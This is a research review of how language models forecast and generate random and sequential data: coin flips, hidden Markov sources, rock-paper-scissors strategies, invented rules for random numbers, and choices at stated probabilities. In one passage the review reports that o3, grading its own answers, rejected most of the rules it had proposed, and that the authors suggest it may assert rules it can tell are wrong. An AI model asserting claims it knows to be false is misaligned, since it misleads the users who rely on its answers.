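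After 256 flips, they measured an extra loss of only 0.020 bits per prediction in the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 in the one with 14 billion. The forecasts differed from the ideal ones by about three or four percentage points on average, but by more than 20 in the worst cases. A constant discount of γ = 0.88 would by itself add roughly 0.04 bits of loss, which is another reason to doubt that the values fitted to a changing coin apply to a fixed one.

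The same models also made cautious forecasts from small samples. After four flips, the raw share of heads gives one side a probability of zero in about half the prompts. Averaged over different orders of the flips, the models' forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian learner who adds half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail to the counts. As the number of flips grew, the Bayesian learner stopped matching the models better than the raw share did, because the learner's forecast and the raw share become nearly the same.

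Chlon and colleagues looked for the source of the order effects by changing the position information that Qwen2.5-7B receives for each token. Restarting the position numbers for each example reduced the variance in its forecasts across orders by a factor of about 21, but slightly raised its log loss. They also trained small transformers from scratch on independent flips. A model without position information ignored order completely, as its design guaranteed. Models with position information were sensitive to order, but their variance was thousands of times smaller than Qwen's, which suggests that training on independent flips nearly removes the order effects that position information makes possible.

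The two papers can both be right, because they measured different things. Falck and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, as a single Bayesian learner's would be, and found that over long continuations they aren't. Chlon and colleagues measured how much worse the model's next forecast is than an ideal learner's, and found that the average gap is small after many flips. That result is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants one forecast from a long record of flips, but less so for someone who has only one short record, in one particular order, or who wants the model to generate a hundred more outcomes to treat as data.

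### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used fairly small open models, whose token probabilities researchers can read. Gupta and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Claude because this wasn't possible with them. They considered estimating the probabilities from many sampled answers, but thought this would be expensive and that the companies' settings could distort the results. The closed chat models that Falck and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

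The nine models that Li and colleagues tested are more recent, and the largest, Qwen3.5-397B, has 397 billion parameters. Some abilities improved beyond the smallest models. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3.8-27B followed the share of heads in a record of 64 flips almost perfectly, with a slope of 0.97. The slope was at most 0.32 in the three smallest models.

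Larger models were no better at weighing evidence. Li and colleagues gave models the same 64 flips either as a list or as a summary, such as "48 H outcomes and 16 T outcomes". An ideal learner would give either version the same weight as 64 new flips. The models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 new flips, as before, and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. The same model can therefore give the flips too little weight as a list and too much as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

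Letting the models reason in writing first did help. Once they had written out the counts, the 64 flips were worth between 58 and 67 new ones in either format. Their answers followed the written counts, even when a model had miscounted the heads.

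## Can pretrained models learn real sequential dependence from the prompt?

Looking for a pattern improves predictions when the sequence has one. Suppose a machine prints heads and tails equally often overall but repeats its last outcome 80% of the time. A predictor that uses only the counts is right 50% of the time, while one that has learned this first-order rule is right 80% of the time. The second predictor's log loss is about 0.72 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. The rule is also easy to detect, because twenty flips typically give odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of this machine over a fair coin.

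A predictor that assumed 80% repetition in every sequence would do just as well on this machine without learning anything. On a fair coin it would still be right half the time, but its log loss would be 1.32 bits. So to show that a model has learned a dependence, researchers also need to test it on independent sequences. If those sequences are evenly balanced, they need to look at the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy.

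### Sequences with a hidden cause

In the hardest sequences that researchers have tried, a hidden state carries over from step to step. Suppose someone has one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time, and secretly swaps them with probability 0.1 after each flip. This is a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain of hidden states (here, which coin is in use) where each state produces visible outcomes with its own probabilities.

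An ideal predictor who knows this set-up tracks the probability that each coin is in use. After one head, she is 90% sure that it came from the first coin. Allowing for a swap, she puts the chance that the next flip uses that coin at 82%, so she forecasts heads with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.76. Her forecast is 0.80 after two heads, but 0.60 after a tail and then a head. A first-order chain can't reproduce this difference, because its forecast depends only on the last flip, which is heads in both sequences.

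In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested open Qwen and Llama models on 234 such sources. The sources had 2 to 64 hidden states and up to 64 visible symbols, mostly written as letters. The researchers drew 4,096 sequences from each source and checked the models' predictions after 4 to 2,048 symbols.

They compared the models' accuracy with that of a predictor given the source's true probabilities. The predictor uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely series of hidden states, then forecasts from the last one. Its forecasts are slightly worse than optimal because it ignores any uncertainty about the hidden state, although the paper calls it the theoretical optimum. After two heads in the example, it would forecast 0.82 instead of 0.80.

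Accuracy depends only on which symbol a model ranks highest, so they also measured the Hellinger distance between the model's forecast P and the true one Q:

√(1 − Σ √(PᵢQᵢ))

This distance is 0 when the forecasts are identical and 1 when they share no possible outcomes. A forecast of 70% heads is about 0.08 away from a true probability of 80%.

For most sources, the models' accuracy approached the benchmark as the sequence grew. The Hellinger distance shrank too, so the models were learning probabilities and not just the most likely symbol.

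The models learned more slowly when the source had high entropy, meaning more randomness in the hidden changes and in the symbols each state produces, or when it mixed slowly, meaning the hidden state keeps its influence for a long time. The paper measures mixing by a number between 0 and 1, with higher values for slower mixing. For two coins swapped with probability s, the number is 1 − 2s, so it is 0.8 in the example and would be 0 if the swaps were themselves fair coin flips. For some sources with 16 hidden states and either very high entropy or slow mixing, Qwen2.5-7B still fell short of the benchmark after 2,048 symbols. But these sources are hard for any predictor. With eight hidden states and a mixing rate of 0.99, even the benchmark needed 512 symbols to reach its best accuracy.

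### Comparison with other methods

Dai and colleagues also ran standard methods on the same sequences. The models generally did better than all of them.

| Method | How it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Counts what followed the current symbol | Best of the counting methods, but can't reach the optimum when symbols only partly reveal the state |
| Trigram | Counts what followed the last two symbols | Learns more slowly, because each context is rarer |
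| Spectral | Combines the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples | Unstable at first, near the optimum with long sequences |
| Baum–Welch | Fits a hidden Markov model by repeated adjustment | Slow and often unreliable |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | Trains from scratch on the sequence | Unstable |
| Small transformer | Trains from scratch on the sequence | Unstable, but better than the LSTM |

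The small transformer had only one sequence to learn from, unlike the transformers that learned to estimate chains by training on many chains. Its poor result therefore shows the value of previous training more than any weakness of transformers.

The result for Baum–Welch did not hold up when Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave the algorithm ten random starting points per sequence and up to 200 rounds of adjustment. It then performed strongly even on very short sequences, where language models still lagged. However, it had the advantage of being given the number of hidden states.

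### Did the models also face independent sequences?

None of the 2025 study's sources was a biased coin, because the mixing rate was always at least 0.5. Some sources produced completely random symbols, but on those every guess has the same expected accuracy, so you can't tell from accuracy whether a model is following false patterns.

The 2026 study had better controls. It tested 12 open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 75 sources. In some sources the hidden state never changed, and in others it was redrawn at random at every step, so the visible symbols in both were independent draws with fixed frequencies. After 4,096 symbols, the distance between the ideal forecast and that of Qwen3-8B, one of the strongest models, had no clear relation to entropy, so the model was not clearly worse on random sources than on structured ones. Llama and Gemma models were further from the ideal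 than Qwen models when entropy was high, and OLMo models did worst. False patterns could explain these differences, but so could other errors. The results also come from very long sequences, in which most chance patterns have averaged out.

Most of the models failed on the easiest source, which produced the same letter every time. Dai and colleagues had seen similar trouble with short, very repetitive sequences in their earlier study. They suggest that models rarely see such repetition because developers filter it out of training text.

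### How far back do the models look?

Every earlier flip of the two coins affects the ideal forecast, but a few recent flips are often enough to approximate it. After four heads in a row, for example, the ideal forecast is 0.81 whether a long run of heads or a long run of tails came before them. A model could therefore come close to the ideal without tracking the hidden state.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. They asked what order of Markov chain would predict as accurately as each language model. For Qwen3.5-9B, the typical order was between 3 and 5, depending on the type of source. Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest of the six, did no better than a first-order chain on half of the sources in two of the four types. The language models' forecasts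 kept improving for the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols.

But the models held more information than they used in their forecasts. The researchers could read the ideal predictor's belief about the hidden state from a model's internal activations with high accuracy. When they replaced that belief with another, the model's forecasts moved towards what the new belief implied. As a control, they repeated the reading on independent and first-order sequences. It worked surprisingly well for three of the four types there too, so some of the apparent tracking comes from general features of the activations. They used these sequences only to check the readings and didn't report how well the models predicted them.

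Dai and colleagues ran similar interventions on Qwen3-1.7B. The representation that most consistently influenced the model's forecasts was that of a simple predictor in which each of the last four symbols adds its own weight. They draw the more modest conclusion that models approximate the ideal from a limited window of recent symbols, even where a longer memory would predict better. The two papers agree that the forecasts fall short of ideal but, for most models, are much better than those from first-order counting.

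### Predicting mice and rats

Dai and colleagues also tried their method on recorded animal behaviour. Seven mice had watched for a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel towards it to earn water. Given more than a thousand earlier trials, a language model predicted the mice's choices with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists designed for the task.

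This is weaker evidence of sequence learning than it seems, because the prompt included what the mouse saw on each trial. When the researchers left that out and kept only choices and rewards, accuracy fell to about chance, so the model must have relied heavily on the link between what the mouse saw and what it did.

In a second dataset, the choices depended more on history. Rats chose between two sides whose chances of reward drifted over time, with no visible cues to guide them. Longer sequences improved the language model's predictions only slightly, and it still predicted much worse than a specialized model.

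### Which player made these moves?

In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a game of rock-paper-scissors between two unnamed players and asked which strategy each player was using. The prompt described nineteen possible strategies. Sixteen produced independent sequences with fixed frequencies, such as 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The other three were Markov rules: copy the opponent's last move, play what would have beaten it, or play what would have lost to it.

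All seven models identified Markov players less often than fixed-frequency players on average, though for GPT-5 the difference was not statistically significant. The moves provided ample evidence, since a simple program that chose the strategy under which they were most likely identified every player correctly, even from 100 rounds. For example, a player who moves at random has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of copying the opponent 99 times in a row.

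The models did worse in longer games. Between 100 and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on Markov players and from 87% to 66% on fixed-frequency players. The table gives results for four other models on Markov players. Its last two columns come from a separate test, in which the models were given the true history and predicted only the next move.

| Model | Player identified, 100 rounds | Player identified, 1,000 rounds | Next move right | Next move right when player identified |
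|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 42% | 14% | 53% | 67% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 82% | 78% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 80% | 83% | 90% |

DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner are both DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only Reasoner writes out its reasoning. The large difference between their results suggests that much of the difficulty is in working through a long record, which written reasoning makes easier.

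The fixed-frequency players also reveal false alarms. When DeepSeek Reasoner named a Markov rule after 100 or 200 rounds, it was always right, but after 1,000 rounds it was right only 68% of the time. When DeepSeek Chat named one after 1,000 rounds, it was right less than 10% of the time. These errors include naming the wrong rule and naming a rule for a player who had none.

Testing a mix of players also showed that one apparent improvement was misleading. When the researchers laid out a 100-round game as a table, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 72% to 98% on fixed-frequency players but fell from 58% to 29% on Markov players. The model had apparently become more likely to answer that a player had fixed frequencies, whether or not that was true.

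*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) lacks this safeguard. It reports that leading models beat programmed rock-paper-scissors opponents more often than people do. But all 15 opponents had exploitable patterns, so the result can't show how the models would play against an opponent with no such pattern.

### Recognizing a rule and following it

The Markov rules in the game are deterministic, so a model that has identified the player should get every next move right. As the table shows, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5-mini got only about two-thirds right even after identifying the player. Wang and colleagues also had models continue a game for another 1,000 rounds. DeepSeek Reasoner could usually still identify players whose rules depended on the last two rounds, but it followed those rules less reliably than rules that depended on only the last round. The prompt's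 instruction to avoid repeating short patterns may have contributed to such errors, since a fixed rule can produce those patterns.

A model could match the true player's overall frequencies without finding the right strategy. Of 282 incorrect strategies from the models, 42% came within two percentage points of those frequencies, measured by total variation distance.

In a final experiment, the researchers removed the game and had models continue sequences of the letters A, B and C from chains of order 1, 2, 4 or 8. They scored each continuation by how much more probable it was under the true chain than under the letters' overall frequencies. An overly predictable continuation can outscore a faithful one on this measure. For the machine that repeats itself 80% of the time, a faithful continuation would score about 0.28 bits per symbol, while an endless run of heads would score 0.68 because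 it always takes the more likely option. The researchers therefore also compared the transition probabilities in each continuation with the true ones, and found that a high score didn't always mean a close match.

Up to order 4, the models' continuations often reflected the sequential dependence in the prompt. At order 8, most models' scores dropped sharply. An eighth-order chain on three letters has 6,561 contexts, so even the longest prompts, with 2,048 letters, couldn't contain most of them. But giving models the full table of probabilities didn't reliably help, and scores stayed comparatively stable for a program that counted contexts in the prompt and backed off to shorter ones.

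## Do models see patterns in sequences that have none?

Models tend to write coin flips that switch sides too often, and many invent a rule for random numbers when a prompt asks for one. Neither finding shows that models see patterns when they predict random sequences, because writing a random sequence, judging whether a sequence is random, explaining a sequence and predicting the next outcome are separate tasks. A model could write too few streaks and still predict real coin flips well.

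### Generating random flips

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked several OpenAI models for random flips of a weighted coin and stated its bias in the prompt. For each of thirteen biases, they collected 200 sequences per model and kept the first 50 flips of each. Their main model was text-davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since retired. It got the overall share of tails about right, but the share varied too little between sequences, and the sequences had too few long runs. GPT-4 also avoided long runs, though less strongly, while the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT did not clearly avoid them. When the stated bias was 50%, most of the output alternated between heads and tails.

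A simple formula reproduces some of this. Suppose the coin should land tails with probability p, and tails made up a share m of the last five flips. The formula then makes the next flip tails with probability 2p − m, limited to the range 0 to 1. For a fair coin, three heads and two tails in the last five flips make tails 60% likely, and five heads make it certain. No run can therefore exceed five, whereas about 54% of sequences of 50 real fair flips contain a run of six or more. The formula matched text-davinci-003's output better than a simulated coin did, but the model also reused certain longer strings of flips more often than the formula predicts.

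In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) had six models flip 20 coins at a range of temperatures. A fair coin switches sides 3.5 times in eight flips on average, but most of the models switched about five times, even at high temperatures. This is a switch rate of 71%, compared with about 60% when people make up random sequences. The small-sample bias that Miller and Sanjurjo found doesn't distort this count. GPT-3.5 was again an exception and wrote some long runs. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with HTHH.

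More recent models have the same trouble with digits. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a digit from 0 to 9, each with equal probability. When the prompt listed all its earlier draws, the model used the digits about equally often but tended slightly to move away from recent ones. When the prompt gave only the last draw, the model moved away from it much more strongly, mostly jumping between 7 and either 1 or 2.

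Training after the base stage may be partly responsible for poor random choices. With written reasoning turned off and no earlier draws in the prompt, Qwen3-8B gave 66% of its probability to a single digit, and OLMo3-7B-Think gave 69% to one. The base versions of these models gave no digit more than 14%. Their probability was spread more evenly across digits, but this comparison doesn't show that they would write better sequences.

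### Why avoiding runs is different from expecting a reversal

In one sense, every flip that a model writes is a prediction. The model draws it from the next-token distribution, so a model that rarely writes a fifth head in a row must give heads a low probability after four. But it is predicting text that answers a request for random flips. People who answer such a request usually want the result to look random, and a run of six heads doesn't. When a model forecasts somebody else's coin, the flips don't need to look random.

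The correct probabilities can also differ between the tasks. A prompt that asks for flips usually gives the coin's bias, so earlier flips should make no difference. If the prompt lists results without giving the bias, a run of heads is evidence that the coin favours heads, and the predicted probability of heads should rise.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that the layout of the output greatly affects how often models switch sides. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 switched on 65% of flips when it wrote them with spaces in between, but on only 38% when it wrote them as one unbroken string. Llama 3.1 changed by almost exactly the same amount. Removing the spaces made models that had seemed to avoid streaks seem to favour them. If the models avoided runs because of a general assumption that coins reverse, the layout shouldn't matter much.

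Gu and colleagues provide a second reason to separate belief from output. Their models' written reasoning generally described the requested distribution correctly, even though their draws didn't follow it. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters had trouble producing randomness themselves, but when the researchers supplied a random number between 0 and 1, the models converted it into a digit so reliably that a statistical test didn't distinguish the results from uniform draws.

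Van Koevering and Kleinberg found little evidence that models switch too often because they copy sequences people made up, although people also switch too often. They searched more than two million documents of the kind used for training and found only a handful of genuine coin-flip sequences. Most strings of H and T were fragments of computer code, and in them H was followed by another H between 62% and 81% of the time, the opposite of what the models write. Models also switched too often when the prompt replaced coins with other random processes, such as assigning patients to a treatment or control group. Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that models have learned a more general notion of what randomness looks like, but they haven't shown where it comes from.

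### What do models predict after a run?

The best test would give a model many independent sequences that end in runs of one, two, three or more, and record its forecast after each sequence. Very few such measurements exist. The recency discounts that Gupta and colleagues fitted imply that most of their models would strongly expect a short streak to continue, but those values come from a coin whose bias changed halfway through.

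In the closest test of this question, Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave five models a coin-flip prompt that already listed up to four results, then read the probability of heads as the next one. The table below shows the probability that the model gave to another heads after a run of heads and another tails after a run of tails, averaged over the two so that a general preference for heads cancels out.

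| Model | After a run of 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 32% | 41% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Llama 3 | 52% | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 | 49% | 51% | 48% | 53% |

The models differed in whether they predicted that a run would continue or reverse. GPT-4 predicted a reversal with near certainty after a run of any length. GPT-3.5 favoured a reversal after runs of one to three results, but not after longer ones. The two Llama models slightly favoured continuing the run, and more so as it got longer.

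Gemma 2's predictions depended on how many results the prompt listed, and hardly at all on which side had come up. Its probability of heads fell from 72% after two heads to 27% after four, and from 70% after two tails to 21% after four. On its own, the drop after heads could easily be misread as a strong gambler's fallacy.

The same data include a cleaner test of whether order matters. The histories HT and TH each contain one head and one tail, so a predictor that used only the counts would treat them alike. All five models gave heads a probability 23 to 66 percentage points higher after HT than after TH. This could reflect a tendency to reverse the last result or to continue the alternation. Longer histories don't show which tendency is responsible. Either would favour heads after THT, as the two GPT models did. But the Llama models and Gemma 2 gave heads a probability of only 20 to 26%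 after that history.

These results come from one wording per model, and the prompt asked the model to flip a coin, so they may describe how models write flips more than how they forecast them. There were also no earlier flips before any of the runs, so a model shown four heads may have been responding to the run itself or to a record in which every flip was heads.

Li and colleagues report another sign of reversal. After a record of eight flips, Gemma-3-12B gave heads a lower probability on the next flip when the record contained more heads. But when they gave the same model 64 flips and asked directly for the probability of heads on the next one, its answer rose with the number of heads in the record. The two tests differed in both wording and number of flips, so it isn't clear which changed the result.

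### Judging whether a sequence is random

Most people say that TTHTHHTH looks more random than HTTTTTTT, although a fair coin produces each of them once in 256 tries. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If someone asks whether a sequence came from a coin or from a rule, what counts is how much more probable one source makes it than the other. Cognitive scientists write this as

log P(sequence | random) − log P(sequence | rule).

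A very short rule, "one head and then only tails", produces HTTTTTTT, while any rule that produces TTHTHHTH is about as long as the sequence itself. If simpler rules are more probable to begin with, HTTTTTTT is better evidence of a rule than TTHTHHTH is. A judge can therefore be right to suspect that a streak isn't random and still have no reason to predict how it will end.

Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether a list of coin flips came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. They used nine repeating strings, such as alternating heads and tails, and gradually lengthened the lists. At first, text-davinci-003 was highly confident that the flips were random. At some length, which varied by string, it quickly became highly confident that they were not.

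They also gave the model 20 sequences of truly random flips. As these got longer, its average probability for "random" stayed at about 0.6, while for the repeating strings it fell almost to zero. The model clearly distinguished the two kinds of sequence, but it still gave "non-random" a probability of about 0.4 when there was no pattern to find.

Whether this underestimates the probability of "random" depends on what "non-random algorithm" means, which the prompt didn't specify. If it means a short repeating string, a few dozen random flips should rule out every such string, and the probability of "random" should approach 1. If it means any program, some program will reproduce any list of flips, so more flips provide little further evidence against a non-random algorithm.

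A sudden switch doesn't prove that a model noticed the pattern either. OpenAI's smallest available model, text-ada-001, also changed its answer along an S-shaped curve, but at around 50 flips for every string, which suggests it was responding to the length of the list.

The switch also appeared in what models wrote. When the prompt contained enough repetitions of a three-flip string, a later version of GPT-3.5 went from writing random-looking flips to repeating the string almost perfectly, even when the prompt described a weighted coin. Following the pattern was reasonable. A fair coin would produce 39 flips that repeat their first three only about once in 69 billion tries, so the prompt's description was far more likely to be wrong.

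### Does a model pick one explanation or weigh several?

Bigelow and colleagues took these abrupt switches as evidence of model selection, which means forecasting from only the most probable explanation. Model averaging instead combines the forecasts of all the explanations, weighting each by its explanation's probability. The ideal learner described earlier averages, for instance when she combines a coin's forecast with a chain's.

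Suppose a learner considers only two explanations for a list of coin flips, a fair coin and strict alternation starting with heads. She starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. Each flip that fits the alternation has probability 1 under alternation and one half under a fair coin, so it doubles the odds of alternation. The last two columns show the probability she gives to the flip that would continue the alternation.

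| Alternating flips so far | Probability of the alternation rule | Forecast if she averages | Forecast if she selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 53% | 50% |
| 9 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 11 | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 14 | 94% | 97% | 100% |

A learner who selects one explanation ignores a pattern until it becomes the more probable explanation, then relies on it completely. A weak false pattern is therefore less likely to mislead her than a learner who averages, but her predictions are worse once a false pattern becomes more probable than the alternative. Bigelow and colleagues describe an intermediate, "soft" version in which the learner raises each explanation's probability to some power before averaging, which gives the most probable one extra weight.

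But averaging also produces an S-shaped curve. In the example, the probability of alternation climbs from 10% to 90% within six or seven flips, because that takes an 81-fold change in the odds. This would look abrupt in a list that grows from a few flips to a hundred. The judgement task is an even weaker test, because the model has to state directly how probable the random explanation is, and any learner that updates by Bayes' rule will change that answer quickly once the evidence builds up. A switch would show selection only if it were faster than the evidence justifies.

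The lead author's later work supports this reading. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive S-shaped curves by assuming that a learner adds up evidence in log-odds and that each further example counts for a little less. The curves fitted Llama-3.1-8B's behavior well as examples of a persona's answers accumulated in its prompt. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same kind of curve, with a tipping point, for models that infer the structure of a graph from their prompts.

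*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the behaviour of small transformers trained from scratch as an average of two Bayesian predictors, weighted by how probable each one is. One predictor assumes that the task is among those seen in training, and the other allows for new tasks. The term "model selection" can be confusing here, because *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) uses it for tracking how probable each class of explanation is while averaging within the classes. This doesn't require the learner to pick a single explanation.

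### Explaining random numbers

The most striking evidence of invented patterns comes from number series. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models 724 series of five integers and asked them to explain the regularity in each in one sentence. (The title refers to Francis Bacon's phrase for the human habit of supposing more order in the world than there is.) Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number each time, and the models explained nearly all of the simplest ones correctly. Another hundred series were random numbers between 1 and 99.

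An answer about a random series counted as acceptable if it gave a rule that fitted all five numbers or called the series random. On average, only 26.8% of answers were acceptable. When Ishikawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that allowed the model to answer that the series was random, the average rose to 78.0%.

| Model | Acceptable, original prompt | Called the series random, original prompt | Acceptable, "random" allowed |
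|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% |

Most of the failures under the original prompt therefore seem to come from its wording. A request to explain the regularity implies that there is one, and four of the five models usually stopped inventing rules when the prompt allowed another answer. Llama 3.3's share of acceptable answers rose from 0% to 86%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash kept inventing rules at the same rate, so the wording can't be the main cause for that model.

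The models also kept inventing rules when the numbers looked more orderly. In another hundred series, such as 17, 25, 33, 43, 50, the numbers were random except that each was larger than the one before. Even with "random" allowed, only 20% of Llama 3.3's answers and 46% of GPT-4.1's were acceptable. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did much better, at 85% and 91%.

Another weakness of the task is that many rules fit any five numbers. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 answered that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 while those in even positions rise by 24. This rule fits, and the researchers accepted it. But any two numbers fit a constant step, so only the final 32 tests the rule, and about one random series in 200 would pass by chance. If rules can be complex enough, one can always be found, because a fourth-degree polynomial passes through any five numbers. For 2, 33,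 9, 25, 51, it gives −68 as the next number.

An acceptable rule therefore doesn't show that a model has understood a random series. It may be a better example of pattern-hunting than a rejected rule, since the pattern is real but arose by chance. The rejected rules show a different fault. GPT-4.1 explained 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as alternately adding 31 and subtracting 24, which works for the first three numbers but fails at the fourth, because 9 plus 31 is 40, not 25. A model that makes this mistake has stated a rule that contradicts the data, rather than read too much into them.

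Ishikawa and colleagues used o3 to grade all 3,620 answers to the original prompt. In a pilot, o3 gave each of 21 explanations one of four labels, and 17 of its labels matched the ones the researchers had chosen themselves. Only one of its four errors turned an acceptable answer into an unacceptable one, and none did the reverse. The pilot covered only four series, so it can't rule out systematic errors, but errors at this rate couldn't account for a rise from 26.8% to 78.0%.

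Because o3 was also one of the five models, it graded its own answers. Under the original prompt, it called 28 of the 100 random series random and proposed a rule for the other 72. As grader, it rejected 48 of those 72 rules. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that o3 either can't check its rules properly while looking for them, or asserts them although it can tell they are wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the grading prompt revealed how the series had been generated. But checking most of the rules takes only simple arithmetic, which o3 could have done before it answered.

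Models also mention patterns without being asked to. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play slot machines and searched their written reasoning for keywords. After a series of losses, some responses described the machine as hot or cold, although its outcomes were independent. When models could vary their bet sizes, language about patterns became more common in four of the six, by 0.8 to 7.9 percentage points. But a keyword count can't show that these ideas influenced the bets, and a model may mention a streak only to dismiss it. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a related error in models and people, seeing connections between groups and traits that the evidence doesn't support.

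To find out whether a false explanation affects prediction, researchers would have to ask for both an explanation and a prediction. Ishikawa and colleagues didn't ask for a sixth number, which would be 82 under GPT-4.1's rule for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. If the model had predicted 82, the invented rule would have shaped its forecast. If it had spread its probability over the numbers from 1 to 99, it would have given the rule only because the question suggested there was one.

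## When a model must name one outcome, does it maximize?

When a prompt gives the probabilities of two options and asks for one of them, recent language models nearly always name the likelier option, even when told to choose at random in those proportions. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the answer is for.

### Three probabilities of heads

Wagner and Abend distinguish three meanings of an output probability, which require different values and methods. The table uses the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

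| Meaning | Right value for "heads" | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: how often writers would continue the text with "heads" | Depends on the writers | Train on text, then let the model continue a sentence |
| Event: how often the coin lands heads | 70% | Ask the model to state the probability as a number |
| Response: how often someone who wants to be right should say "heads" | 100% | Train on instructions and rewards, then ask for a prediction |

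Completion and event probabilities differ because people don't report everything they see. They seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green.

Event and response probabilities differ when the speaker hasn't seen the outcome. Suppose a text describes a witness who watched the coin land and will now report the result. If witnesses are truthful, the next word should be "heads" 70% of the time. If the text instead describes someone who knows the bias and has to guess before the coin lands, the next word should always be "heads", because that is the sensible guess. A model trained only to predict text would therefore maximize here if it had learned perfectly and the guessers in its training text were sensible. If those guessers matched instead, a base model should learn to match too.

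Pretraining, the initial training on text, pushes a model towards completion probabilities. Instruction tuning can keep the same log loss, but it uses examples of good answers, and a good answer to a request for a prediction is the likelier outcome. Training with rewards pushes the model further towards that answer. None of these stages aims directly at the event probability, but if someone asks how likely heads is for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best answer is "70%". A model that always gives its best answer can therefore state 70% and then predict heads every time without contradicting itself.

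### Picking a letter with a stated probability

Foster tested the choice rule separately, with a task that states the probabilities so the model doesn't have to estimate them. The prompt offers two letters, with no opponent and no prizes. If J is the named letter and its probability is 3/4, the instruction is "Choose J with probability 3/4 and the other letter with probability 1/4."

He used nine probabilities between 1/100 and 99/100 and started a new conversation for every reply. Three commercial models gave 120 replies per probability, 60 for each order of the two letters. Three open models gave 480, or 240 for each order, both with written reasoning and with immediate one-letter answers. The table shows how often each model picked the named letter.

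| Model | Answer | Stated 1/4 | Stated 1/2 | Stated 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Reasoning | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Reasoning | 2% | 84% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Reasoning | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 | Reasoning | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | Reasoning | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Reasoning | 2% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 | Immediate | 0% | 75% | 100% |
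| Qwen3.8 | Immediate | 21% | 66% | 89% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Immediate | 69% | 81% | 89% |

A model that picked a letter with probability 3/4 would have about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of picking it in all 120 replies. Across the eight unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini never picked the less likely letter in 960 replies each, and Luna picked it six times.

The models' immediate answers varied more. When the letters had unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 picked the more likely one in all 23,040 replies, at temperatures up to 1.5. Qwen3.8 seems to roughly match the stated probabilities, but it picked a letter with a stated probability of 1% in 18% of replies, more often than one with a stated probability of 10%. Nemotron favoured whichever letter the instruction named, and picked it 56% of the time even when its stated probability was 1%. Written reasoning removed most of these differences, and reduced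 Nemotron's choices of the less likely letter from 1,450 to 46 out of 3,840.

Listing order mattered most when the probabilities were equal. Gemini picked the named letter in 35% of replies when it came first and 67% when it came second, so it picked the second letter about two-thirds of the time either way. Pooling the two orders gives 51%, which doesn't show this effect. With unequal probabilities, order made almost no difference to the models that reasoned, but it still affected Nemotron's immediate answers. At a stated probability of 1/4, Nemotron picked the named letter 48% of the time when it came first and 90% when it came second.

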